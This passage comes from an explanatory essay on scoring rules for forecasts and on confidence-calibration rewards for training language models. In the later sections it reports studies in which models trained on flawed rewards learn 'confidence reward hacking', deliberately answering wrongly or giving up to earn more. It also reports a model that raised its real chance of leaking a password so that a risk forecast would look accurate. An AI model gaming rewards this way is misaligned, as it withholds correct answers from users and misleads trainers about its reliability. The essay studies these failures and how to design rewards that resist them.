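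Proper weighted scores avoid that last problem because an honest report still gets the best expected score. But they may add little. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* explains that a model that can express the true probabilities and has enough data will learn them from training on any strictly proper score. Weights can therefore help only if the model will be wrong somewhere, and users whose stakes differ from the trainer's may then get worse forecasts.

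However, choosing an ordinary score also means choosing threshold weights. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster that reports 0.1% raises its average penalty by 0.00008 under the Brier score and by 0.014 under the log score. That error would keep a town that evacuates at 0.5% from evacuating. This is a good reason to prefer the log score when using an unweighted score for rare disasters, if training on it is stable.

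The case for an unweighted score is stronger when people care only about whether a disaster will happen. Allen and colleagues note that established scores for yes-or-no events are enough for that purpose. Weighted scores have more to offer when the forecast must also describe how severe the disaster will be.

### Weighting the question

A trainer can keep an ordinary score and still give questions about dam failures more weight than questions about celebrity divorces. The weight multiplies every possible reward for a question by the same factor, so it changes the size of the penalties but not the best report. With a weight of 5, a forecaster that believes an event has a 10% chance but reports 5% loses 0.0125 under the Brier score instead of 0.0025.

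This matters because a model uses the same parameters for all its questions. Some changes to those parameters would improve its dam forecasts but worsen its divorce forecasts, and the question weights determine whether training makes those changes.

Training on five times as many dam questions has the same average effect as giving each dam question a weight of 5. It is usually better, because five questions provide five separate outcomes, whereas the weight counts a single lucky or unlucky outcome five times. This approach also works with the original version of GRPO, which cancels any weight on a question by dividing that question's rewards by their spread.

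This kind of sampling differs from the oversampling that Wessel and colleagues warn about, which repeats the weeks in which the river flooded and so teaches the model to exaggerate the chance of a flood. A trainer can add more weeks from towns on flood plains without causing this problem, as long as they include the dry weeks too. They may pick towns because they flooded last year, but not because they flooded in the week the model has to forecast.

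Question weights are safe only if the forecaster cannot influence them. Suppose a trainer wants to scrutinize high forecasts more closely, so weeks with a stated risk above 5% get a weight of 5 and the rest get a weight of 1. A forecaster that believes the risk is 10% expects a score of −0.45 if it reports 10% and −0.0925 if it reports 5%, so it reports 5%. Selecting cases by the forecast is a sound way to check calibration, as Lerch and colleagues say, but the forecaster's reward should not depend on that selection.

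The weight must also not reveal the outcome, and fixing it in advance does not guarantee this. Consider all the questions that look the same to the forecaster, and let v̄ᵢ be the average weight of those that end in outcome i. The derivation for outcome weights then applies with v̄ᵢ in place of wᵢ, so the best report is

rᵢ = v̄ᵢqᵢ / Σ v̄ⱼqⱼ

This equals the honest report only if the average weight is the same for every outcome the forecaster thinks possible.

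For example, suppose the trainer receives private flood warnings and gives a weight of 5 to weeks with a warning and 1 to the others. Warnings precede 60% of floods and 10% of dry weeks, so the average weight is 3.4 for weeks that end in a flood and 1.4 for dry ones. A forecaster that cannot see the warnings and believes the risk is 10% gets the highest expected reward by reporting 21%, even though the trainer set every weight before the outcome. If the forecaster can see the warnings, its honest forecast is 40% after a warning and 4.7% without one, and reporting those figures earns the highest expected reward under the same weights. The weight should therefore depend only on information that the forecaster also has.

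With language models, hindsight could easily cause such a leak. Someone rating the importance of an old question about a bank's solvency will probably rate it higher if they know the bank later failed. A rater who sees only the question, and does not know the answer, avoids this.

A question's weight applies equally to all its possible answers, but the trainer can ask separately whether the river will pass 5 metres and give that question a larger weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this.

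### Finding the better of two forecasters

Proper weighted scores are compatible with honesty, but a trainer needs another reason to use them. One possible reason is that they make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better at predicting extremes.

Lerch and colleagues tested this with the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard method in economics. The test statistic is the average difference between two forecasters' scores, divided by the estimated standard error of that average. A value above about 2 or below about −2 counts as evidence of a real difference. The test's power is how often it detects a difference that exists.

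Lerch and colleagues began with a set-up from Diks and colleagues, in which the data follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster reports that distribution, and the other reports a Student t distribution with the same variance but fatter tails. The region of interest is everything below a threshold. Lerch and colleagues chose the number of observations so that about five would fall below the threshold, which takes 32 observations for a threshold of −1 and about 800 for −2.5. They repeated each comparison 10,000 times.

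The weighted scores seemed to work better at more extreme thresholds, but the samples were also larger there, and the unweighted log score did about as well on the same samples. When Lerch and colleagues tested for a difference in one direction only, the unweighted log score had much higher power than the weighted scores at the most extreme thresholds.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics from 1933, explains why. Suppose the data come from one of two fully specified distributions, f₀ or f₁. Among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the most powerful one uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability (or density) of the whole sample under f₁ divided by its probability under f₀. Taking logarithms gives

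Σ log f₁(yₜ) − Σ log f₀(yₜ)

This is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores, so comparing unweighted log scores already uses the best possible statistic. The Diebold–Mariano test is slightly worse than ideal because it has to estimate its cut-off from the data.

A weighted score discards evidence that the likelihood ratio uses. The fat-tailed distribution in this experiment also has a sharper peak than the normal distribution, with a density at zero of 0.49 compared with 0.40. Observations near zero therefore help show which forecaster is right about the extremes.

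The lemma does not apply when both forecasters are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues also tried a case that should have suited weighted scores. The three forecasts, which differed only for positive values, were a normal distribution, a distribution with a heavy right tail, and an equal mixture of the two. Each sample had 100 observations. When the data were normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score became better at ranking the mixture above the heavy-tailed forecast as the threshold rose.

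When the data had the heavy tail, the mixture should have beaten the normal forecast. But as the threshold rose, the weighted scores favored the mixture less often, and the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score increasingly favored the normal forecast. If no observation passes the threshold, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the tail, and the forecaster that gave less wins. This could also explain some of their success with the normal data, where the better forecast had the lighter tail.

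This is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates forecasts of catastrophes. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a week, there is a 90% chance that none will happen in 100 weeks. If none does, a score focused only on catastrophes would rank a complacent forecaster above an honest one. Over enough weeks, the honest forecaster would rank higher, but the evaluator might not have that long.

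Lerch and colleagues found limited benefits from weighting in real data too. When they compared forecasts of US growth and inflation, the threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the models similarly to the unweighted version. The differences between models were generally less statistically significant under the weighted score.

### Forecasts that matter in only one region

Holzmann and Klar reply that these tests miss the purpose of weighting. Someone who cares only about floods wants to ignore a forecaster's mistakes about dry weeks, even if those mistakes show that the forecaster's overall distribution is wrong. They also point out that every forecast in the second set of experiments was correct for negative values, so ignoring that half of the distribution could not remove any irrelevant errors.

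Their own simulations include such errors. The data are again normally distributed. One forecast is correct for positive values but has too heavy a left tail, while the other is correct for negative values but has too heavy a right tail. The two are equally far from the truth overall. With 100 observations, tests based on unweighted scores chose the first forecast about 2.5% of the time, as expected by chance. But someone interested only in positive values should clearly prefer the first forecast, and tests based on weighted scores chose it much more often.

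Holzmann and Klar also applied the symmetric and asymmetric models from their S&P 500 comparison to 1,525 days of Deutsche Bank's share returns. The unweighted log score showed no significant difference between them, with a test statistic of −0.39. On losses of at least 1%, which made up 30% of the days, the censored log score gave 2.38 in favour of the asymmetric model. Over all gains it gave −1.93 in favour of the symmetric model, just short of the usual cut-off of about 2 in either direction. The two models seem to have different strengths that cancel out in the overall score. But Holzmann and Klar compared many combinations of models, regions and scores, so a few of their statistics might pass the cut-off by chance.

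The Neyman–Pearson lemma can be adapted to someone who cares about only one region. The two hypotheses now specify the probabilities inside the region and leave the shape of the distribution outside it open. Let A₀ and A₁ be the total probability that the two forecasts give to the region. Outside the region, the data could follow the same shape g under either hypothesis. An observation there contributes

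(1 − A₁)g(y) / ((1 − A₀)g(y)) = (1 − A₁) / (1 − A₀)

to the likelihood ratio, so the unknown shape cancels. An observation inside the region contributes f₁(y)/f₀(y), as before. The logarithm of the whole ratio is then the difference between the two censored log scores. If the honest river forecaster gives "no flood" a probability of 0.90 and a rival gives it 0.80, any dry week adds log(0.90/0.80), or 0.118, in favour of the honest one.

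Holzmann and Klar proved that the censored log score gives the most powerful test among those that use scores focused on the region. For a single observation, they proved that this test is the most powerful of all tests. De Punder and colleagues extended this single-observation result to a series of observations. The region can change over time if the evaluator fixes it before each outcome, so a town could watch for water above 4 metres in winter and 3 metres in summer. They also showed that the conditional score, which ignores how likely the region is, does not give a most powerful test.

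These theorems assume that one of the forecasts is exactly right inside the region. Usually both are wrong, and De Punder and colleagues acknowledge that there is then generally no most powerful test. They therefore ran simulations, in which censored scores had competitive power throughout. They also applied the scores to data on financial risk, inflation and climate, using a procedure that keeps every model it cannot rule out as the best. Censored scores typically left fewer models than other ways of focusing on a region. This is a reason to choose censoring over other weighted scores, but it does not show that weighting beats an unweighted score.

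Lerch and colleagues and their critics are answering different questions, so both can be right. An unweighted log score is better for finding out which forecaster has the correct distribution. A town choosing among imperfect flood forecasters should also look at a censored score, if enough floods have happened to make that score informative. The town can do this even if developers trained every candidate on an unweighted score.

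### Weather models trained on weighted scores

The most direct evidence on training comes from wind forecasts. Wessel and colleagues taught a model to exaggerate in an experiment with an improper weight, but most of their work used the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is proper. They trained simple linear models to predict a distribution of wind speeds two days ahead from the average and spread of 18 weather simulations. They used data from April 2019 to December 2020 for training and from January 2021 to March 2022 for testing.

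When the score counted only thresholds above the 90th percentile of wind speed, forecasts for that range improved by about 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% for the best group of stations. With the 80th percentile, the average gain was about 0.8%. The much larger gain from the improper weight was measured only on occasions when strong winds occurred, so it can't be compared with these figures.

Forecasts improved for strong winds but got worse overall. With the 90th percentile, the ordinary CRPS over all wind speeds became 3.64% worse for one type of distribution and 2.85% worse for another. Groups of stations with larger gains for strong winds also had larger overall losses.

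Wessel and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss. One was to give thresholds below the 90th percentile a weight of 1 and those above it a weight of 21. For one of the distributions, this kept nearly all the improvement for strong winds and cut the overall loss from 3.64% to 1.58%. The other was to train one model on each score and average their distributions. Giving 60% of the weight to the model trained on the ordinary score kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the loss. Averaging also lets users change the balance later without retraining, so it keeps some of the flexibility of an unweighted forecast.

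They also used artificial data to show that, with a limited sample, a weighted score can help even when the model is able to match the true distribution exactly. They drew 1,000 values from a distribution with one parameter for the position of its main body and another for the heaviness of its tail. When both were unknown, the ordinary CRPS estimated the position precisely but the tail poorly, and the threshold-weighted CRPS did the reverse. When the position was already known, the two scores estimated the tail parameter about equally well.

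A more flexible model might forecast extremes better without forecasting ordinary conditions worse. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) tested this on winter winds in the Netherlands. The study compared linear models with neural networks that take a map of predicted winds around each weather station as input. The researchers searched for weights that gave a good balance between forecasts of all winds and forecasts of winds above 12 metres per second, rather than picking a weight by hand.

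The linear models again showed a strong trade-off. Putting all the weight above 12 metres per second improved the Brier score for some thresholds above 15 metres per second by up to about 20%, but made it around 50% worse for some lower thresholds. The neural networks showed no noticeable trade-off. With the best weights, their forecasts were about as good as before up to 12 metres per second and roughly 5% better above that.

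Hakvoort and colleagues call this surprising, but the weights partly explain it. The best weight for the neural networks emphasizes strong winds only very mildly, rising from about 1.2 in calm air to 1.9 at 20 metres per second. One of the weights they selected for the linear models is much steeper, rising from 0.02 to 1.02. When they trained the networks with that one, the forecasts became substantially worse at most wind speeds and no better even around 15 metres per second. The networks apparently learned about storms partly from ordinary days, and the steep weight discarded that information.

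The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of score. Replacing the linear model with a neural network improved the Brier score by 10% to 15%, two or three times as much as weighting the network's score did. Hakvoort and colleagues therefore advise careful thought about whether tuning the weights is the best use of computing time.

### What an ordinary score can miss

The strongest evidence for weighting concerns calibration. A forecaster can be calibrated over all outcomes but badly calibrated for extremes, because errors on the few extreme cases barely affect overall calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* calls a model tail calibrated if extreme winds occur as often as it predicts and, when they do, are as strong as it predicts.

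The study used three-day wind forecasts for the same 124 British stations and counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about 2.5% of observations, as extreme. It compared a linear model with two neural networks. One network sets the centre and spread of a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the other generates 250 possible wind speeds without assuming any shape. All three models were poorly calibrated for extremes after training on the ordinary CRPS, so greater flexibility did not solve the problem.

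The researchers trained each network 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration. But among the networks that forecast a normal distribution, some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others were severely miscalibrated, a difference that CRPS alone would not have revealed.

The study then tried two additions to the ordinary score. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS multiplied by 5, which gave thresholds above 12.5 metres per second six times the weight of the rest. The other was a direct penalty for poor tail calibration over many forecasts. The table shows the change from training on the ordinary CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

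| Model | Addition | CRPS | CRPS above 12.5 m/s | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted score | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |
| Network, normal shape | Weighted score | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Network, normal shape | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
| Network, free shape | Weighted score | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |
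| Network, free shape | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | +57% |

The weighted score cut tail miscalibration by almost half in every model and barely worsened the ordinary CRPS. The direct penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the models, but it made the forecasts less accurate, even for extreme winds. The 187% figure looks worse than it is because the linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, that model's tail calibration improved more than its overall calibration worsened.

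These results weaken the case for training only on an unweighted score, but not the case for letting users decide for themselves how bad each kind of error is. A model that reports 2% when the risk is 4% misleads every user whose threshold for acting is between the two. Proper weighting can correct that error without making the reported probability depend on anyone's view of which errors are worse. A trainer could also get part of the benefit without weights by training several models on the unweighted score and keeping the one with the best tail calibration on separate data.

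But wind above 12.5 metres per second is not a catastrophe, and the study could not use higher thresholds because too few observations exceeded them. Wessel and colleagues had the same difficulty. Weighting brought little benefit when they trained models on a single station. It helped consistently only when they combined many stations, and higher thresholds required more of them.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to language models, because neither Mantic nor the two studies by Turtel and colleagues used a censored or outcome-weighted reward.

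The amount of data may be the main obstacle. Wessel and colleagues trained on 641 days at 124 stations, which gives up to 79,000 forecasts, about 7,900 of them above the 90th percentile. A single station, where weighting barely helped, would have about 64 above that threshold. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues had 7,076 training questions in total, mostly about ordinary news. Adding high-stakes questions would emphasize them without changing the score, and would also supply the data that a weighted score needs.

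## When the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence

A language model chooses the answer its confidence is scored on, so it can get a perfect confidence score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly stating the maximum safe dose of a medicine. If the reward is only the Brier score of its stated confidence, the model averages −0.24 when it gives its best answer and honestly reports 60% confidence. If it instead gives a dose that is certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible score. The log score has the same flaw, with an average of −0.67 for the honest attempt and 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

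The score is still proper, because the stated confidence is honest in both cases. A proper score makes it best to report honest confidence in a given answer, but it doesn't ensure that a better answer scores higher. A model that is sure it is right also earns 0, but it can be sure only on questions it finds easy, whereas it can give a wrong answer to any question.

### Paying for correct answers too

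The bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which Damani and colleagues add to the Brier score, removes the incentive to fail on purpose. If c is the stated confidence, the model earns 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Let p be the chance that the answer is correct. An honest model reports c = p, and its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An honest attempt earns, on average, the chance of getting the bonus minus the average Brier penalty. At a 60% chance of success, that is 0.36, while a deliberate failure earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state for any answer is the true chance that it is correct, and that among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be correct earns the most.

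The same bonus does not fix the problem for the log score. At a 60% chance of success, the bonus adds 0.60 on average but the log penalty subtracts 0.67, so the model still scores higher by giving up. At a 1% chance, a bonus of 1 adds 0.01 on average and the penalty subtracts 0.056. A larger bonus helps only when the chance of success is above some threshold. As the chance approaches zero, the average value of any fixed bonus shrinks faster than the penalty, so there are always some hard questions on which the model earns more by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough bonus does work for any bounded proper score.

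In the experiments, adding the Brier score also improved calibration on mathematics, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The benefit partly carried over to new kinds of questions. On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier score had an average gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model.

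These results support the combined reward, but they do not show that models exploit the flawed ones.

### A test for rewards that a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, looked for such exploitation and worked out which rewards allow it. They call it confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly or abstains because it then earns more reward by stating low confidence.

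They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. With smooth functions, the model has no incentive to game the reward exactly when

f′(c) = (1 − c) · m(c) and g′(c) = −c · m(c), with m(c) never negative

f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first line is the condition for a proper score, with m(c) as the threshold weight. (Tan and colleagues write it with the opposite sign.) The second line adds a requirement for models that choose their answers. At the lowest possible confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

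It is enough to check this at the bottom of the scale. An honest model with a chance p of being correct earns on average

V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p)

When p rises, the model gains because it is correct more often, and its reward also changes because it reports a higher confidence. The effect of the changed report is p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p), which is zero for a proper score. That leaves

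V′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so f − g is smallest at zero confidence. If f − g is not negative there, a better chance of being correct never lowers the reward. If m(c) is also positive everywhere, a better chance always raises the reward, and the honest confidence is the only best report.

Tan and colleagues apply the test to a version in which the Brier score counts k times:

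f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc²

At zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right, so it would do better by giving up, which earns 0. The next table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at several chances of success.

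| Chance of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (giving up) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the doubled Brier score, the reward is lowest at a 25% chance of success and rises from there. A model at 40% would therefore gain a little by becoming slightly more accurate, but it would gain more by giving up. Giving up remains the better option until the model's chance of success reaches 50%, or about 65% with the log score.

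### Raising the stakes without making failure pay

Tan and colleagues prove that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number keeps it safe. They did not study questions with different stakes, but their theorem implies that a trainer can give the dosage question a weight of 5 if the weight multiplies both the correctness bonus and the Brier score. Multiplying only the Brier score by 5 gives the model a reason to answer incorrectly.

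That second choice would make the model give up more readily on the questions that the trainer considers most important. With a confidence penalty k times the usual size, giving up earns more reward on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below (k − 1)/k, which is 80% for k = 5 and 90% for k = 10. The choice is still tempting because the worry about medical questions is often that the model will be wrong and sound certain.

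A trainer might instead multiply the penalty only when the answer is wrong. This is an outcome weight, and it leads the model to understate its confidence. The table compares these choices for a model with a 70% chance of being correct. The last row applies the correction for outcome weights, in which the scorer calculates the model's best report for it.

| What the trainer multiplies by 5 | Best confidence to state | Average reward for trying | Reward for giving up |
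|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reward | 70% | 2.45 | 0 |
| The Brier score only | 70% | −0.35 | 0 |
| The penalty for wrong answers only | 32% | 0.22 | 0 |
| The penalty for wrong answers, corrected | 70% | 0.22 | 0 |

The corrected version passes Tan and colleagues' test, so a trainer can penalize errors more than underconfidence and keep both incentives. The bonus only needs to be as large as the amount the confidence score subtracts from a correct answer with a stated confidence of 0. That amount increases if the trainer adds penalties for doubting correct answers, but not if the trainer adds penalties for confident errors.

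### Do models find the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained three small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, but trained only Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets. They used variants of GRPO that do not divide by the spread of the rewards. The grader counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

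Rewarding the confidence score alone had the predicted effect. With either the Brier or the log score, Qwen 2.5 answered less than 0.1% of questions correctly on every dataset. The other two models answered at most 2.5% correctly on any group of questions.

The HotpotQA-Modified dataset gives more detailed results. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten passages, two of which contain the evidence for the answer. The modified version removes two passages. Easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. The table below shows the results for Qwen 2.5, with the Brier score of its stated confidence over all questions in the last column.

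| Reward in training | Easy, correct | Medium, correct | Hard, correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.73% | 42.50% | 21.00% | −0.549 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.17% | 41.84% | 20.28% | −0.204 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 52.96% | 23.23% | 9.58% | −0.119 |
| Correctness + log | 20.22% | 6.19% | 2.04% | −0.042 |
| Brier alone | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | −0.000 |

Doubling the Brier score reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. As the theory predicts, the model gave up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong.

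The more the model gave up, the better its confidence score became. A developer who looked only at calibration would choose one of the worst models in the table. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can also hide the problem if gains on easy questions outweigh deliberate failures on hard ones.

At the last step of training with the doubled Brier score, all eight responses shown for one question gave essentially the same company name, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another question, six responses amounted to "unknown" with a confidence of 0, and the other two offered a guess with a confidence of 60 or 70. On a third, none of the eight offered a guess.

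How bad this is on the hard questions is debatable, because the evidence needed to answer them is missing and many users would prefer "unknown" to a guess that is usually wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge leaving open what a model should do when abstaining is appropriate. But on DeepMath-103K, where the problems do have answers, the same reward taught Qwen 2.5 to give up on problems it could have learned to solve, leaving it with almost no correct answers, compared with 42% after training on correctness alone.

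### When a gameable reward does no harm

Models did not always exploit the flawed rewards. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 answered 31.9% of the hard questions correctly after training with the doubled Brier score and 32.3% after training on correctness alone, even though, by the formula, giving up should have earned a higher reward on most of those questions. On the original HotpotQA, neither the doubled Brier score nor the log score with a bonus lowered accuracy by more than about a percentage point.

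Gemma also kept its accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified with the log score plus a bonus, although the doubled Brier score made it give up on many questions. This is surprising because the log version makes giving up the better-rewarded choice over a wider range. Qwen 3 reached its highest accuracy on DeepMath-103K, 79%, with the log version. That comparison is hard to interpret because more than half of the responses from the model trained on correctness alone had an invalid format.

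Gemma abstained on 42% of the hard questions before training with the log score and a bonus, and on only 9% afterward. It therefore had abstentions for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Other models may not learn to give up because none of their sampled responses is an abstention. Tan and colleagues leave open why some models don't learn to give up. Because of these exceptions, a small pilot run without any gaming is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

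Limiting how low the stated confidence can go can make a log score safe. Tan and colleagues tested a version with a bonus about 5.3 times as large relative to the log score, which makes giving up unattractive above a confidence of 1/203. The lowest confidence the model could express was 1/202, so giving up was always unattractive. Accuracy on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions was 20.93%, almost the same as when only correctness was rewarded.

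Rewards that pass the test can still affect how often a model tries to answer. On the hard questions, Qwen 3 abstained 6% of the time after training on correctness alone. After training on correctness plus the Brier score, it abstained 25% of the time, close to its rate before training. Part of the reason may be that the combined reward gives very little for trying when success is unlikely. At a 10% chance of success, the average reward for trying is 0.10 under correctness alone but 0.01 under the combined reward, which makes trying only slightly better than abstaining.

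A safe reward does not guarantee honest reports either. In a few early runs, including one with correctness plus the Brier score, Qwen 2.5's confidence settled at 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. One response included an explanation that the answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was using a scale of 0 to 10. The problem mostly did not recur when they repeated the runs, and they used the repeated runs in their comparison.

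### Letting the model decline

A proposal by Kalai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, scores abstentions separately from wrong answers. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the evaluator chooses a threshold t, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 when the threshold is 50%, 3 when it is 75% and 9 when it is 90%. An answer with a chance p of being correct earns on average

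p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer when its chance of success is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. A deliberately wrong answer is never worthwhile, because abstaining always earns more when the threshold is above zero.

This turns out to be closely related to the reward of Damani and colleagues. Imagine asking the same question under every threshold from 0 to 1. The model states one confidence c, which commits it to answering under every threshold below c and abstaining under the rest. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the total reward is

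f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a correct answer

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these integrals are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is correctness plus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is a sum of this kind plus one fixed amount for correct answers and another for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. Stating a confidence of 0 is the same as abstaining under every threshold, so it earns 0 without those fixed amounts.

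Sometimes a trainer wants the model to abstain when its chance of success, p, is low, for example because a wrong dose could kill someone. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe reward, choosing a confidence s, and subtracting f(s) from the reward for correct answers and g(s) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe s as the level below which abstaining is better, but for correctness plus the Brier score the actual cut-off is higher. An honest attempt then earns (p − s)² on average, while giving up with a confidence of 0 earns s², so trying is better only when p is greater than 2s. A trainer who wants a cut-off of 50% must set s to 25%, which creates the same incentives as doubling the Brier score.

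If the grader can recognize abstentions, a simpler option would be to give each one a fixed reward of t². An honest attempt earns p² on average under the combined reward, where p is the model's chance of being correct, so the model would attempt an answer when p is above t. Deliberately wrong answers would still earn at most 0, and the trainer could set a higher t for questions with higher stakes.

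### Making the remaining errors lean one way

Rewards that pass the test all favour the honest confidence, but they differ in how much they penalize overstating and understating it. The Brier score penalizes overstating a probability as much as understating it by the same amount. Weighting every threshold in the abstention quiz equally gives a less symmetric reward, which is c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

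If a model has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers its average reward by 0.130, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier score, both errors lower it by 0.040. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%, but the reward still passes the test because, at 0% confidence, a correct answer earns no less than a wrong one. A confidence score therefore doesn't have to be bounded in both directions.

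Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards, starting with correctness alone and then several that penalize underconfidence more. The Brier version and several that penalize overconfidence more came later in the order. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average confidence was 32 percentage points above its accuracy after training on correctness alone, and 18 points above it with the reward that penalized underconfidence most heavily relative to overconfidence. The gap was 2 points with correctness plus the Brier score and less than 1 with the equal-weight reward. The general trend also appeared on other datasets and models, although neighbouring rewards sometimes swapped positions.

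These averages combine larger errors in opposite directions. After training with correctness plus the Brier score, the same model understated its accuracy by 9 points on easy BigMath questions and overstated it by 19 points on hard ones. Some of this error is unavoidable, because Tan and colleagues sorted the questions by how often another model had solved them, and an honest forecaster without that information will look too confident on the hard group. The overconfidence still matters if a trainer's high-stakes questions are also the hard ones.

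Penalizing overconfidence more heavily can also slow learning. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 reached 41% accuracy with correctness plus the Brier score but only 26% with the equal-weight reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model that starts out overconfident can quickly raise its reward by producing more low-confidence responses. Those responses are less likely to be correct, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

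### Accurate forecasts of one's own failures

The same problem arises when a model's behaviour determines the risk that someone is forecasting. Developers may want to predict the worst failure among billions of uses after testing a system on only thousands of inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trained models so that such predictions about them would be more accurate. The forecasts come from a separate, fixed procedure by Jones and colleagues. It scores how close the model comes to failing on each test input, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to more inputs.

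The training objective was to reduce the error of this forecast. A model can do this by failing less often when the forecast is too low, but also by failing more often when the forecast is too high. Similarly, a flood forecaster who also operated the dam could reduce their error by opening the gates whenever they had predicted too much water.

Schwarzer and Niekum saw this happen in a game where a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. In a run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

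Their main safeguard, an "improving-only mask", acts on the gradients, the signals that tell the training algorithm how to adjust the model. For each input, the mask keeps the signal only if following it would lower the risk score. This blocks signals that would raise the true risk to match a forecast that is too high. The risk can still rise, because all inputs share the model's parameters and lowering one score can raise another. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also measured the risk directly. With the mask, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

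A different constraint was used for cases where the model should change as little as possible. It lets a risk score rise back to its value before training but penalizes any increase beyond that value. In a harder version of the password game, this constraint reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4, and the highest leak probability still fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average.

The mask only blocks certain updates, whereas the correctness bonus makes the safer behaviour earn more. The mask also depends on the risk score measuring the right thing. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained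 version in none.

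## When the training algorithm reweights outcomes by itself

Even with a proper reward and equal weight on every outcome, training can teach a forecaster to understate rare risks. The original version of GRPO does this because, after subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, it divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division keeps updates similar in size across questions, which makes training more stable.

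On a forecasting question, all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. Their rewards usually spread out more after one outcome than after the other, so dividing by the spread gives the two outcomes different weights, even though nobody chose those weights.

### How the division moves the best report

The four responses from earlier put the chance of a flood at 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, when the true chance is 10%. The table shows how the division changes the push each one gets under the Brier score.

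| Reported chance of flood | Push after a dry week | Push after a flood | Average push | Average push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.78 | −1.07 | +0.594 | +0.071 |
| 10% | +0.73 | −0.75 | +0.580 | +0.073 |
| 30% | +0.18 | +0.34 | +0.193 | +0.033 |
| 60% | −1.68 | +1.47 | −1.367 | −0.177 |

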